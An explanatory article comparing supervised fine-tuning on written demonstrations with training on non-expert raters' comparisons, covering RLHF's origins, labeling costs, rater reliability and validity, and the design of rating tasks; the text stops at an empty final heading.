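# Fine-tuning language models on comparisons by non-expert raters instead of curated supervised data

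## What it means to train a language model on people's choices

A language model is a program that produces text, such as the one behind a chatbot. Developers build it in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the model with far less data, gathered for a purpose such as answering questions or summarizing documents. Some of this data comes from people who write good answers for the model to imitate, and some from people who compare answers the model has produced and choose the better one.

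Choosing an answer is usually easier than writing one, so people without professional knowledge of a subject can supply many choices. The best-known way to train on these choices is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version for games and simulated robots in 2017, and by early 2022 OpenAI had made models trained with RLHF the default for its paying customers.

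### Why predicting text is not following instructions

During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the token that actually follows would have had a slightly higher probability. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model has learned a good deal of grammar, fact and style, because these help it predict the next token. To write, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

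This procedure doesn't reward a model for doing what somebody asks. An instruction is only the start of a document to be continued, and many documents that start with an instruction don't go on to answer it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, as a school worksheet might. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave a similar example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), saying that a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might get an account of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that Ouyang's team fine-tuned on human data, answered that people went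 to the Moon and took pictures.

GPT-3 probably already had the ability to write an explanation for children before it was fine-tuned. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the fine-tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that users had found hard to bring out through careful prompt wording, and reports that it used less than 2% as much computation and data as pretraining. On that account, fine-tuning mostly changes which of its possible responses a model gives.

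### One prompt, two kinds of data

Ouyang and colleagues print a prompt that asks for a stuffed zucchini recipe to be turned into a shopping list. One of their raters, the people they paid to write and judge answers, wrote a plain list of nine ingredients. An answer like this, written by a person for the model to imitate, is called a demonstration. GPT-3 answered the same prompt with a single sentence about baking time, which was the next step of the recipe. InstructGPT also began with a stray line about baking, but then listed ten items with quantities. If a rater read the two model answers and picked InstructGPT's, that choice would be a comparison.

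| | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| What the rater sees | The request and the recipe | The request, the recipe and two model answers |
| What the rater supplies | A list of nine ingredients | A choice of the list with quantities over the baking instruction |
| What training does with it | Makes that written list more probable | Makes answers like the chosen one more probable than answers like the other |

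The comparison holds much less information, recording only that one answer beat another. It leaves out that the winning answer contains a stray line, that most of its quantities appear nowhere in the recipe, and that it tells the shopper to buy zucchini pulp as well as zucchini. Developers make up for this partly by collecting many comparisons and partly by having raters rank several answers at once. A ranking of four answers yields six comparisons, and a ranking of nine yields thirty-six.

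Training on demonstrations is called supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. It works much like pretraining, except that the text is a set of prompts with good answers, and the training program raises the probability of each answer token by token. The method is simple, and its results depend directly on what people wrote. In another demonstration from the same paper, a rater summarizing a news story wrote that there were 860,000 jobless claims, but the figure in the story was 866,000. SFT raises the probability of that answer just as it would if the figure were right, so developers who rely on demonstrations put effort into curating them, which means selecting and checking them before training.

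Training on comparisons takes more steps. The developer has the model produce several answers to each prompt, and raters choose among them. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to score any answer by predicting how raters would judge it. The language model, now called the policy, then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Learning from scored attempts in this way is called reinforcement learning. It needs a reward model because it uses far more answers than people could read. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. A newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

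The two routes are often used one after the other. Ouyang and colleagues first used SFT on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts to get a model that at least attempted the task. They then collected rankings of model answers for about 33,000 prompts and trained on those. This order makes sense because raters can't give much useful feedback by choosing between two recipe fragments when the task is to write a shopping list.

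### Where the method came from

Learning from choices is older than language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) traces its reward model to "learning to rank", a field whose methods order search results using people's explicit judgements or the links they click. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), two reinforcement learning groups independently proposed, in 2011, to define a program's goal by preferences between behaviors instead of numerical rewards. The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" (RLHF) appeared roughly a decade later.

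The work that most later papers build on is by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It involved no language at all. Their programs played Atari games and controlled simulated robots, and contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and said which they preferred. The contractors had a task description of one or two sentences and needed three to five seconds for a typical choice. People judged less than 1% of what the programs did, and a learned reward model scored the rest. The researchers wanted a method for tasks where a person can recognize good behavior but cannot demonstrate it. A backflip by a one-legged robot is a good example, because almost nobody could work the joints by hand, yet anyone can see whether the robot landed upright. (For the backflip itself the raters were the researchers, who made 900 choices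 in under an hour.)

Two groups applied the idea to written text in 2019. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) learned a reward from existing ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles. Raters scored each summary on a three-point scale instead of comparing summaries, but the researchers could derive comparisons from the scores. They argued for the approach partly on cost, because reference summaries by human writers are more expensive than ratings, and ratings are more expensive than preferences.

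Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied RLHF to GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. The method was meant for tasks where supervised datasets are "unavailable or insufficient" and no automatic score captures what people want. Raters saw four continuations or summaries of a text and picked the best. Showing four at once let them compare more answers for each text they read. The team used 5,000 of these choices to teach a style, such as cheerful or vividly descriptive prose, and up to 60,000 for summaries. The policy generated two million answers in training, so the reward model judged far more answers than the raters did. Stiennon and colleagues later continued the work on summaries with larger models, and Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from single tasks to the varied requests of OpenAI's customers.

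### Who counts as a non-expert

Christiano and colleagues wrote of "non-expert" preferences, and their contractors knew neither the simulated environments nor the learning algorithm. For text, it is more useful to call raters non-experts if the developer chose them without regard to professional knowledge of the subject. A physician is a domain expert when judging an answer about drug doses, but not when judging a summary of a football match or a piece of computer code. The term covers very different people, so evidence about one kind of non-expert may not apply to another.

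The term "non-expert" most readily suggests anonymous crowdworkers, who pick up small paid tasks online and may never exchange a message with the researchers. Böhm and colleagues used ratings from five crowdworkers for each summary and averaged the scores. Ziegler and colleagues had somewhat more control because their supplier, the data company Scale AI, mixed items with known answers into its freelancers' work and filtered out those who did badly on them.

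Trained contractors supplied the data for OpenAI's best-known studies after 2019. Stiennon and colleagues built their own rating website instead of using a crowdsourcing marketplace. They paid recruits to go through training and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Pay was hourly, so nobody earned more by rushing. The researchers answered questions in a shared chat room, discussed disagreements in video calls and dismissed the weakest performers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test that measured, among other things, how often a candidate ranked answers as the researchers did. Of the 19 who answered a survey, roughly nine in ten had a university degree and none had a doctorate.

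These raters were non-experts in the sense that nobody hired them as chemists or lawyers, but they did have training. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) treats a good education and excellent English as normal requirements for the job. The early OpenAI results therefore show that educated generalists can train a language model when they have detailed instructions and regular feedback. The results provide little evidence about what an unsupervised crowd would have produced.

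Ordinary users are the third main source, through the answers they click on, approve or reject in the course of their own work. They have no training as raters and may not be able to tell whether an answer is true, but they know what they meant to ask, which a contractor has to guess. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters read prompts by strangers and could misjudge what the author intended. They also generally told these raters to skip items that required knowledge the raters lacked, which is sensible but leaves the hardest questions with few or no labels. Developers now also use domain experts and other language models for some of this judging.

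### Reliability and validity

A developer has to consider the reliability and validity of labels, whoever provides them. Reliability is how consistently the same rater, or different raters, judge the same item. Validity is how well the labels measure the quality they are meant to measure. In the shopping list example, if a hundred raters all prefer the list with quantities because it looks thorough, their labels are highly reliable. But if the developer wanted a list faithful to the recipe, the labels are not very valid, because they favor a list with invented amounts.

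Something similar happened when Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to pick useful, accurate summaries and to mark down any that contained information absent from the source. The raters tended to pick summaries that copied whole sentences, and the model learned to copy. Raters even preferred the copied text to summaries by human writers, although the researchers thought the human summaries were accurate and conveyed the overall message better. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) offers the explanation that raters want to work quickly, and checking whether a summary copies is much quicker than checking whether it is good. More raters with the same habit would not have helped, because averaging removes errors that differ from person to person but not errors that raters share.

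Reliability was also a problem in that study, and carelessness was only part of the cause. Even the researchers, who knew what they were looking for, picked the same one of four answers only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People can reasonably disagree about whether an accurate summary that misses the main point is better than one that captures the main point but gets a name wrong.

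*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes separate checks for consistency and validity. Agreement among raters shows whether they are consistent, and agreement with experts helps decide which raters to keep. In the OpenAI studies the "experts" were usually the researchers, so the validity check measured agreement with the researchers' own taste. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and define their task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments". That standard is workable for summaries of Reddit posts, but it is harder to defend when the question is medical or when the raters disagree because their values differ.

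## Deciding between written answers and comparisons

A developer with a fixed budget for human data has to divide it between demonstrations and comparisons. The researchers who first promoted comparisons argued that good demonstrations are slow and expensive to produce, and that imitating even good ones teaches a model some wrong lessons. The cost argument has weakened since 2023, because small sets of carefully chosen demonstrations turned out to work well and language models now write many demonstrations themselves.

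### What makes good demonstrations hard to collect

A person who writes a demonstration has to understand the request, know enough to answer it and put the answer into clear prose. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports how long this work took in an OpenAI project. Trained contractors read book passages of around 600 tokens and either wrote a summary of each passage or compared summaries of it. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes. Writing a summary took another 4 minutes, and choosing between two summaries took 1.5. A single comparison therefore took 4 minutes including reading, about 40% less time than the 6.5 minutes for a demonstration.

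Comparisons saved more time when raters made three per passage, because they had to read the passage only once. The researchers calculated that each comparison would then take 2.3 minutes, and in practice it took 1.8. They briefly tried collecting several demonstrations per passage too, but people tended to write much the same summary each time.

Writers also differ in skill. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on Meta's chat models, reports that even proficient raters wrote very differently from one another, and that data from different vendors could produce models of markedly different quality. For *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues wrote 200 demonstrations themselves and tried to give them all the tone of a helpful assistant. They call inventing varied prompts and answering them fully in a uniform style "laborious".

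Developers can avoid paying writers by using text that people wrote for some other purpose, but such text is often poorly suited to the new task. Stiennon and colleagues found that raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary from a widely used dataset. To check whether the raters were mistaken, the researchers examined 143 of the judgements. In 20 of them, the rater had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher than the reference summary. Of those 20 summaries, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. This is probably because the summaries were originally "highlights" on news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. A model that imitated them well would learn to omit the main news and add unsupported facts.

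Existing text also covers only what its writers happened to discuss. About two thirds of the Reddit posts in the same team's training data were about relationships. One remedy is to ask raters to invent prompts. Ouyang and colleagues had to do this at the start because OpenAI's customers seldom sent instructions to the original GPT-3. They asked raters for arbitrary but varied tasks, and for tasks matching the uses described in applications to OpenAI's waiting list.

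Comparisons need prompts too, but a reward model can score answers to prompts that no rater has seen. Ouyang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Stiennon and colleagues could use about 288,000 posts for reinforcement learning, but only about 123,000 had summaries that passed their filters for supervised fine-tuning.

### What a fixed budget buys

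Companies rarely disclose what they pay for human data. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites an estimate of $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written example and a reported cost of $0.67 for a human comparison. These figures come from different projects, but they imply that the two cost roughly the same. They also imply that the examples were written quickly, because at the book project's 6.5 minutes per demonstration, even $1.00 per example would pay about $9 an hour.

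Measured times give a better basis for a budget. Suppose a developer has $10,000 and pays raters $20 an hour, which buys 500 hours of work. The budget and hourly rate are assumed for illustration, but the times below come from the book project.

| What raters do | Minutes per label | Cost per label | Labels for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write one summary per passage | 6.5 | $2.17 | about 4,600 |
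| Make one comparison per passage | 4.0 | $1.33 | 7,500 |
| Make three comparisons per passage | 1.8 | $0.60 | about 16,700 |

At best, the developer gets 3.6 comparisons for the price of one demonstration, but not necessarily 3.6 times as much useful training data. The 16,700 comparisons cover only about 5,600 passages, and they overlap, because a rater who prefers summary A to B and B to C has in effect also chosen A over C. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* also points out that a comparison carries less than one bit of information, while a written summary could carry thousands. Comparisons can still be the better purchase if most of the bits in a summary record only which of several equally good phrasings the writer happened to use.

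The table leaves out the cost of hiring and training raters, and of computing. Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of rater hours to collect their data and about 320 GPU-days (days of work by a single graphics processor) for reinforcement learning on their 6.7-billion-parameter model. They judged that they could not collect an equally expensive set of demonstrations, and never did. They therefore measured their well-known gains over SFT by testing a model trained on expensive comparisons against one trained on summaries that Reddit users had written for free.

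### The objections to imitation

SFT would have drawbacks even if writers cost nothing. Stiennon and colleagues raised three objections to it, which are easier to follow with the training objective in view. For each token in a demonstration, the model has assigned some probability *p* to the token that the writer actually used. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is the sum over the whole answer:

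loss = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

This formula treats serious and trivial errors alike. Suppose a demonstration contains the sentence "The company cut 400 jobs", and count each word or number as one token. For the verb, one model gives half its probability to "cut" and half to "shed". For the number, another model gives half to "400" and half to "4,000". Each model's loss on that token is the same, −log 0.5, or about 0.69. But the second model will write a false number half the time, whereas the first model's sentence is true with either verb. A rater who compares finished summaries can ignore the choice of verb and reject the summary with the wrong number.

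SFT also trains the model to imitate poor demonstrations. If nine writers in ten summarize a story faithfully and the tenth invents a detail, the model that fits the data best will invent a detail about a tenth of the time. *Llama 2* reports this problem with Meta's own data. The SFT model learned from the worst annotations along with the rest, and the skill of the best writers limited its performance.

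Developers can partly correct for this by lowering the temperature, which makes the model favor its most probable tokens. The book project's largest SFT model wrote its best summaries at a temperature of around 0.3, whereas a model at 1.0 uses its learned probabilities unchanged. But lowering the temperature doesn't help when the poor answers are the common ones, and some methods of searching for high-probability text produce repetitive writing.

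The remaining objection to SFT is that one mistake by the model can lead to more. During training, the model always predicts the next token of something a person wrote. In use, it has to continue its own writing, which may already contain a mistake. A model summarizing a post about a woman and her brother might call him her husband in the first sentence, then describe a marriage because that is now the most likely continuation. The demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from such mistakes. The risk grows with the length of the text. If a model had a 1% chance of error at each token (an assumed rate, for illustration), 38% of 48-token summaries and 99% of 500-token answers would contain at least one error.

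Reinforcement learning reduces this mismatch because the model trains on answers it wrote. Using comparisons doesn't reduce it on its own, since a developer can run DPO on a fixed set of answers that other models wrote. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) question the usual claim that a model learns to recover from its mistakes by training on its own output. A language model normally can't delete a token it has written, so it has little opportunity to practice recovery.

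### Is judging easier than writing?

The Llama 2 team used an analogy to explain why raters could improve a model that already wrote better than they did: most people can't paint well, but they can still tell a good painting from a bad one. If this explanation is right, the raters' own writing ability no longer limits the model. The team offered it as a conjecture and did not test it directly.

Computer scientists draw a related distinction between finding a solution and checking one. A completed Sudoku grid takes a minute to check, but filling one in can take an hour. Swamy and colleagues call this difference the generation-verification gap and base a formal argument on it. They began with a puzzle about training. DPO usually trains a policy directly on comparisons, while RLHF first trains a reward model on them and then uses its scores to train the policy. The reward model can't add information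 about what people want, because every score derives from the original comparisons.

They proved that, under idealized conditions, training a policy directly on comparisons produces the same policy as training a reward model first and then optimizing against it. The proof assumes perfect optimization and equally expressive reward models and policies, so that every reward model in the set corresponds to a policy and vice versa. It also assumes that the difference between two answers' scores determines the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. The researchers concede that this last assumption is unreasonable for data pooled from many raters.

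In experiments by Swamy and colleagues, training a reward model first and then applying reinforcement learning worked better than training directly on comparisons. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using the same comparisons, starting model and training algorithm for both methods, and the win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher with a reward model. Their explanation is that a good reward model can be a much simpler function than a good policy. Training directly on comparisons means searching all the policies the network could represent. If the developer trains a reward model first and it turns out to be simple, the search narrows to policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, which takes fewer examples. Swamy and colleagues proved that this method finds the same policy as a direct search of the smaller set would, as long as the reinforcement learning step loses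 nothing.

They use a maze as an example. A reward model can learn what success looks like from just some routes that reach the exit without passing through a wall, each preferred to routes that fail. A network that learns a policy directly from comparisons needs examples that determine which way to turn at every square.

The argument works only if the standard of quality is simpler than the behavior that meets it, and a simple reward model takes fewer examples to train than a complicated one. Summarization appears to meet the first condition, because a reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as one as large as the policy.

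The researchers then looked for tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing. They first asked for two-word summaries, which take so little planning that writing one is about as hard as judging it, and the detour gained about one point at most. They also ranked summaries by ROUGE-L, a score that roughly counts how many words appear in the same order in a human-written reference, and the detour gained nothing. A model can judge by that score only if it has in effect learned the reference, in which case it can also write it out.

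These experiments compare two ways of using the same comparisons, so they support the claim about human raters only by analogy. For people, the time saved by comparing answers instead of writing them depends on how much of the work is understanding the problem and how much is composing the answer. A rater judging a short answer to an arithmetic problem has to solve the problem, and writing down the result then takes a few seconds. Whole books are an extreme case, since the book project's contractors needed over 12 hours on average to read one and a little over an hour to summarize it. Comparing two finished summaries would have saved less than a tenth of the time. The project made comparisons worthwhile by splitting books into passages. Faster comparisons also don't help on tasks where raters can't recognize the better answer.

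### How far a thousand demonstrations go

Zhou and colleagues challenged the idea that a good assistant needs large amounts of human feedback. They made LIMA by fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They wrote 200 of the demonstrations themselves and took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit fiction forum, and 50 from an existing dataset. Crowdworkers then compared LIMA with other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of prompts, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, on 65%.

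To explain the result, Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model gains almost all its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format and style to use. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. Their tests on a smaller model fit this view. Filtering the answers for quality and style raised average helpfulness by about half a point on a six-point scale, and training on varied Stack Exchange questions worked better than training on the same number of how-to articles. Adding examples of the same kind helped little.

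LIMA doesn't show that comparisons are unnecessary. LIMA and DaVinci003 came from different pretrained models, so evaluating one against the other tested much more than the choice of fine-tuning data, and crowdworkers still preferred GPT-4 to LIMA on 57% of prompts. LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations also relied on a good deal of human judgment. The researchers took a Stack Exchange answer only if it was the top answer to a highly rated question and had a score of at least 10, and they picked Reddit stories from among the most upvoted. This selection relied on comparisons that thousands of ordinary users had, in effect, already made by voting.

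Meta also got better results for Llama 2 from a small, clean set of demonstrations. The team set aside millions of examples from outside datasets, used fewer examples of its own and stopped collecting at 27,540. It then compared 180 human-written answers with the SFT model's output and found that the model was often as good as the writers. Though small, this check persuaded the team to shift its effort from written answers to comparisons, of which it eventually collected more than 1.4 million.

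Later research supports the hypothesis most clearly for style. According to *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), earlier work found that a model's formatting and style stop improving after as few as 100 examples, while its reasoning continues to improve with more. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates how much added information a pretrained model needs to perform a task well. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of 545 characters of plain text, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a test of school math to 72.2%. No pretrained model in the study had scored above 29.6% without such help. Reaching the top score on a test of instruction following took a little over 1.25 megabytes, far less than the terabytes used in pretraining. These results suggest that a small amount of added information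 can bring out much of a pretrained model's ability, though it may not bring out all of it.

If pretraining supplies the knowledge, demonstrations are a poor way to add more. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites research in which teaching a model new knowledge during supervised fine-tuning made it invent facts more often. Even an expert's accurate answer can therefore be bad training data if it relies on facts the model never learned, and the expert has no easy way of knowing which facts those are.

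### When models write the demonstrations

The original cost argument depended on people writing the demonstrations. Developers now often have a model expand a small set of human-written instructions into a large dataset, a method that the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes. When Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to produce math data, a demonstration cost them $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011. The $10,000 that bought about 4,600 human summaries would buy more than four million of these demonstrations. A developer who can accept model-written answers no longer has to choose human comparisons just because human writing is expensive.

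Even when answers are inexpensive to produce, developers must choose which ones to train on, because SFT teaches a model to copy mistakes whether a person or another model made them. For Llama 2, Meta sampled many answers to each prompt, used a reward model to select the best and then fine-tuned on it. Meta trained the smaller Llama 2 models on answers selected from the largest model's output. In *TaP* (2025), researchers used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 to build preference datasets, and derived Chinese SFT sets of 19,840 and 24,839 examples from them. In both projects, comparisons by people or models helped determine which answers were used for SFT.

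The models that write the data may also have learned from comparisons. GPT-4, for instance, was trained with RLHF, so a developer who fine-tunes on its answers benefits indirectly from the choices of OpenAI's raters. Model-written data has therefore greatly reduced the need for people to write answers, but it has done less to reduce the need for a person or another model to judge them.

### Dividing the budget

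Raghavendra and colleagues directly tested how to divide a data budget between demonstrations and comparisons, in more than 1,000 fine-tuning runs on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and the tasks were summarization, general helpfulness, instruction following and school math. Below about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. Above that, the best share of comparisons grew with the budget. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations did as well as 20,000 examples with 75% demonstrations.

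Training without any demonstrations worked badly, especially in math. The pretrained model often gave an answer without showing its steps. DPO penalizes large departures from the starting model, so it was poor at teaching a step-by-step format that this model rarely used. Spending up to a tenth of the budget on initial demonstrations largely solved the problem and improved math results by 15–20%.

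The researchers also varied the relative prices, from demonstrations costing ten times as much as comparisons to comparisons costing five times as much as demonstrations. Under most of these prices, it was worthwhile to buy some demonstrations and then spend more on comparisons. The exact thresholds are less certain because the study used DPO and a similar method on fixed datasets, with no separate reward model, and models generated part of the data. In math, even the best mixture improved only modestly on SFT alone.

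Demonstrations are the better choice when the budget is very small, when the model must learn a format it rarely produces unprompted, or when good examples already exist or a stronger model can write them cheaply. They also make sense when judging an answer takes about as much work as writing one. Comparisons become more attractive once the model makes a reasonable attempt at the task and raters can recognize better answers than they could write. They take the least rater time when a rater can judge several answers after reading the material once.

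Most developers use both written answers and comparisons because the better choice usually changes as a model trains. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* found that, in a model with one billion parameters, a minimal amount of SFT taught the form of an answer and reinforcement learning improved the reasoning. However, the rewards came from checking final answers, not from raters.

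One rating task can also produce both kinds of data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new comparisons and new SFT data, including answers sampled from the latest models. For some prompts, Meta had three ranked answers, with an edited answer first, the rater's original choice second and the rejected answer last. The edited answer can serve as both the preferred answer in a comparison and a demonstration, and the rater doesn't have to write it from scratch.

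## Setting up the rating task and the raters

Comparing two answers is easy for a rater, but the value of the comparison depends on which prompts and answers the developer selected beforehand, what it asked raters to judge and whom it hired. OpenAI made these decisions differently across its early projects and reported its mistakes as well as its successes.

### Choosing prompts and answers

Prompts should resemble the requests the finished model will receive. For the comparisons behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's customers supplied about 26,600 of the 33,200 training prompts, and raters wrote the others. Ouyang and colleagues found that about 57% of the prompts called for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Only about 18% involved classification or question answering, which are common in public datasets because a program can score them. When the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples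 from each of two public collections, raters scored the resulting models below one trained on demonstrations for 13,000 prompts.

The prompts also have to suit the raters. Stiennon and colleagues, who worked with Reddit posts, kept only those from forums that a general reader could follow. They removed nearly 20,000 duplicates, along with posts on subjects such as suicide and posts too long for the model.

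The next step is to sample answers. Ziegler and colleagues took four from the same model for each prompt. Raters might have marked down a summary for stopping in mid-sentence, so the researchers kept sampling until a line ended near the length limit and cut the text there. Stiennon's team used a wider mixture, including supervised models, policies from several stages of reinforcement learning and summaries by Reddit users. In about 44% of their roughly 65,000 comparisons, one of the two summaries was human-written. They had no systematic plan for the mixture, but variety is useful. Pairs of very different quality are easy to judge, so they show whether a rater is paying attention. Pairs from one policy are harder, but they resemble the answers that the reward model will have to tell apart during reinforcement learning.

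Comparisons also go out of date, because training changes the policy until it writes answers unlike those the raters saw. Ziegler's team therefore collected labels while the policy trained, keeping at least 1,000 requests waiting for raters and retraining the reward model 19 times. This seemed to help with summaries but made no difference for simple styles of writing, and collecting labels this way left little time to check them. The team recommended instead collecting a batch of labels, training on it, and then sampling new answers from the improved policy for the next batch. Stiennon's team adopted this method.

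The answers should appear in random order, so that a rater's habit of picking the left-hand one doesn't favor a particular model. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), in which 35 raters compared human tutors with AI tutors, randomized both the order of the pairs and the side on which each tutor appeared.

### Scores against comparisons

The simplest way to rate an answer is to score it from 1 to 10. A score can carry more information than a choice between two answers, because it also shows how much better one is than the other. Ziegler and colleagues asked for scores in an early version of their task but dropped them. Two good raters could agree on the order of the answers but use different parts of the scale, so the researchers had to adjust everyone's scores before combining them. Scores also drifted as the policy changed, because raters adjusted to the new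 answers, so an answer that got an 8 in the first week might get a 6 in the third.

The scores also made careless raters harder to catch. If most honest scores were 7s and 8s, someone who entered 7 or 8 without reading could pass the quality filter. The researchers lost little by switching to comparisons, which had been almost as useful as exact numbers in their tests on artificial tasks.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, directly compared the reliability of the two methods. Crowdworkers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. In one version of the task, they scored each term on a nine-point scale. In the other, called best-worst scaling, they saw four terms at a time and picked the most positive and the most negative. A term's best-worst score was the percentage of times raters picked it as most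 positive minus the percentage of times they picked it as most negative. Both versions used the same total number of responses, equal to 20 per term.

The researchers then split the responses at random into two halves, ranked the terms using each half and measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 would mean they were identical. It was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for scores. The gap was wider with less data, and best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with only 30% as many responses. Its advantage was greatest on phrases that took some thought. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for scores. When the same person scored a term twice, the score changed 37% of the time.

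This is good evidence that comparisons are more reliable for short items, but weaker evidence for long answers. The researchers matched the number of responses rather than the time they took, and each best-worst response involved reading four terms and making two choices. Reading four phrases takes a few seconds, but four essays could take half an hour.

Scoring answers and comparing them in pairs can produce different preferences. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people score answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare them in pairs, with ties allowed. They converted the scores into preferences by checking which answer in each pair had scored higher. These preferences differed from the direct comparisons for nearly 60% of 500 pairs.

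That figure overstates the conflict, because in 45% of the pairs one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods chose opposite winners in only 14% of the pairs, though that is about a third of those in which both chose a winner. Some of this disagreement would have occurred even if the format had stayed the same, because people often disagree about close pairs. But the raters' explanations suggest that the format also mattered. In one case, raters comparing two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while raters scoring the answers separately marked the denser one down for ignoring the instructions.

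The evaluation format affected which training data seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, using labels from GPT-3.5 because they had too few from people. They used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers from the same language model. When people evaluated the chosen answers by comparison, the reward model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on scores improved it by 5.3. When people evaluated them by score, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the model trained on scores. A developer who tests a model only in the format used for training may therefore overestimate the improvement.

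### Pairs, best of four and full rankings

Raters who see more than two answers at once don't have to reread the prompt for each comparison. Four answers form six possible pairs, and the question put to the rater determines how many of those pairs get ranked.

| What the rater does with four answers | Pairs settled |
|---|---|
| Compares two of them | 1 |
| Picks the best | 3 |
| Picks the best and the worst | 5 |
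| Ranks all four | 6 |

If a rater picks A as the best of A, B, C and D, we know that A beats the others. If the rater also picks D as the worst, we know that B and C beat D, so only the order of B and C remains unknown. Ziegler's raters picked the best of four, while InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers.

Ranking K answers to a prompt gives K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons, or 36 for nine answers. These 36 are worth less than 36 comparisons on different prompts, because a rater who misunderstood the prompt could get all of them wrong, and because some comparisons follow from others. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so a ranking holds at most about 18.5 bits of information, roughly half of what 36 unrelated choices could hold.

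When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all their pairs of answers into one dataset, each answer could appear in as many as eight separate training steps. After a single pass through the data, the reward model had overfit, meaning it had learned details of those answers that didn't help it judge new ones. Training on all the pairs from a prompt together solved the problem.

Ranking many answers is also hard work. The InstructGPT interface broke up the task by having raters assess each answer separately before ranking the whole set. They scored its overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it followed the instruction or invented facts. The researchers originally asked whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but raters had to speculate too much about how someone might use it, so the researchers switched to narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained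 violent content.

### Strength of preference and ties

A rater can also indicate how strongly one answer beats another. Stiennon and colleagues used a nine-point scale, running from confidence that summary A was better to confidence that summary B was. For each rater, they estimated the confidence level above which the rater's choices would match the researchers' own 80% of the time. They used only choices above this threshold to select the best reward model, but they trained on all the choices. Less confident choices improved the reward model less, but leaving them out of training lowered its accuracy.

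*HEART* (2026) tests how well people and language models give emotional support. Its raters used a five-point preference scale and explained their choices in writing. They didn't see the researchers' scoring criteria, so their choices reflected their own ideas of a supportive reply.

Developers have given conflicting instructions about ties. Ouyang's team encouraged raters to declare a tie when two answers seemed about equally good. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, the researchers told raters to choose "Both are Equal" only when absolutely necessary, and the first five raters listed chose it in 5 of 600 judgements. Bansal's raters had no such restriction and called 31% of their comparisons ties. The last two studies used different material, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap.

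When a rater sees no difference between two answers, a forced choice is nearly random. Allowing ties keeps that noise out of the data, but the usual method of training a reward model can't use ties, and Bansal and colleagues discarded theirs. A scale for how strongly the rater prefers one answer is a reasonable compromise, because the developer can train on a slight preference and still see that it was slight.

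### Writing the instructions

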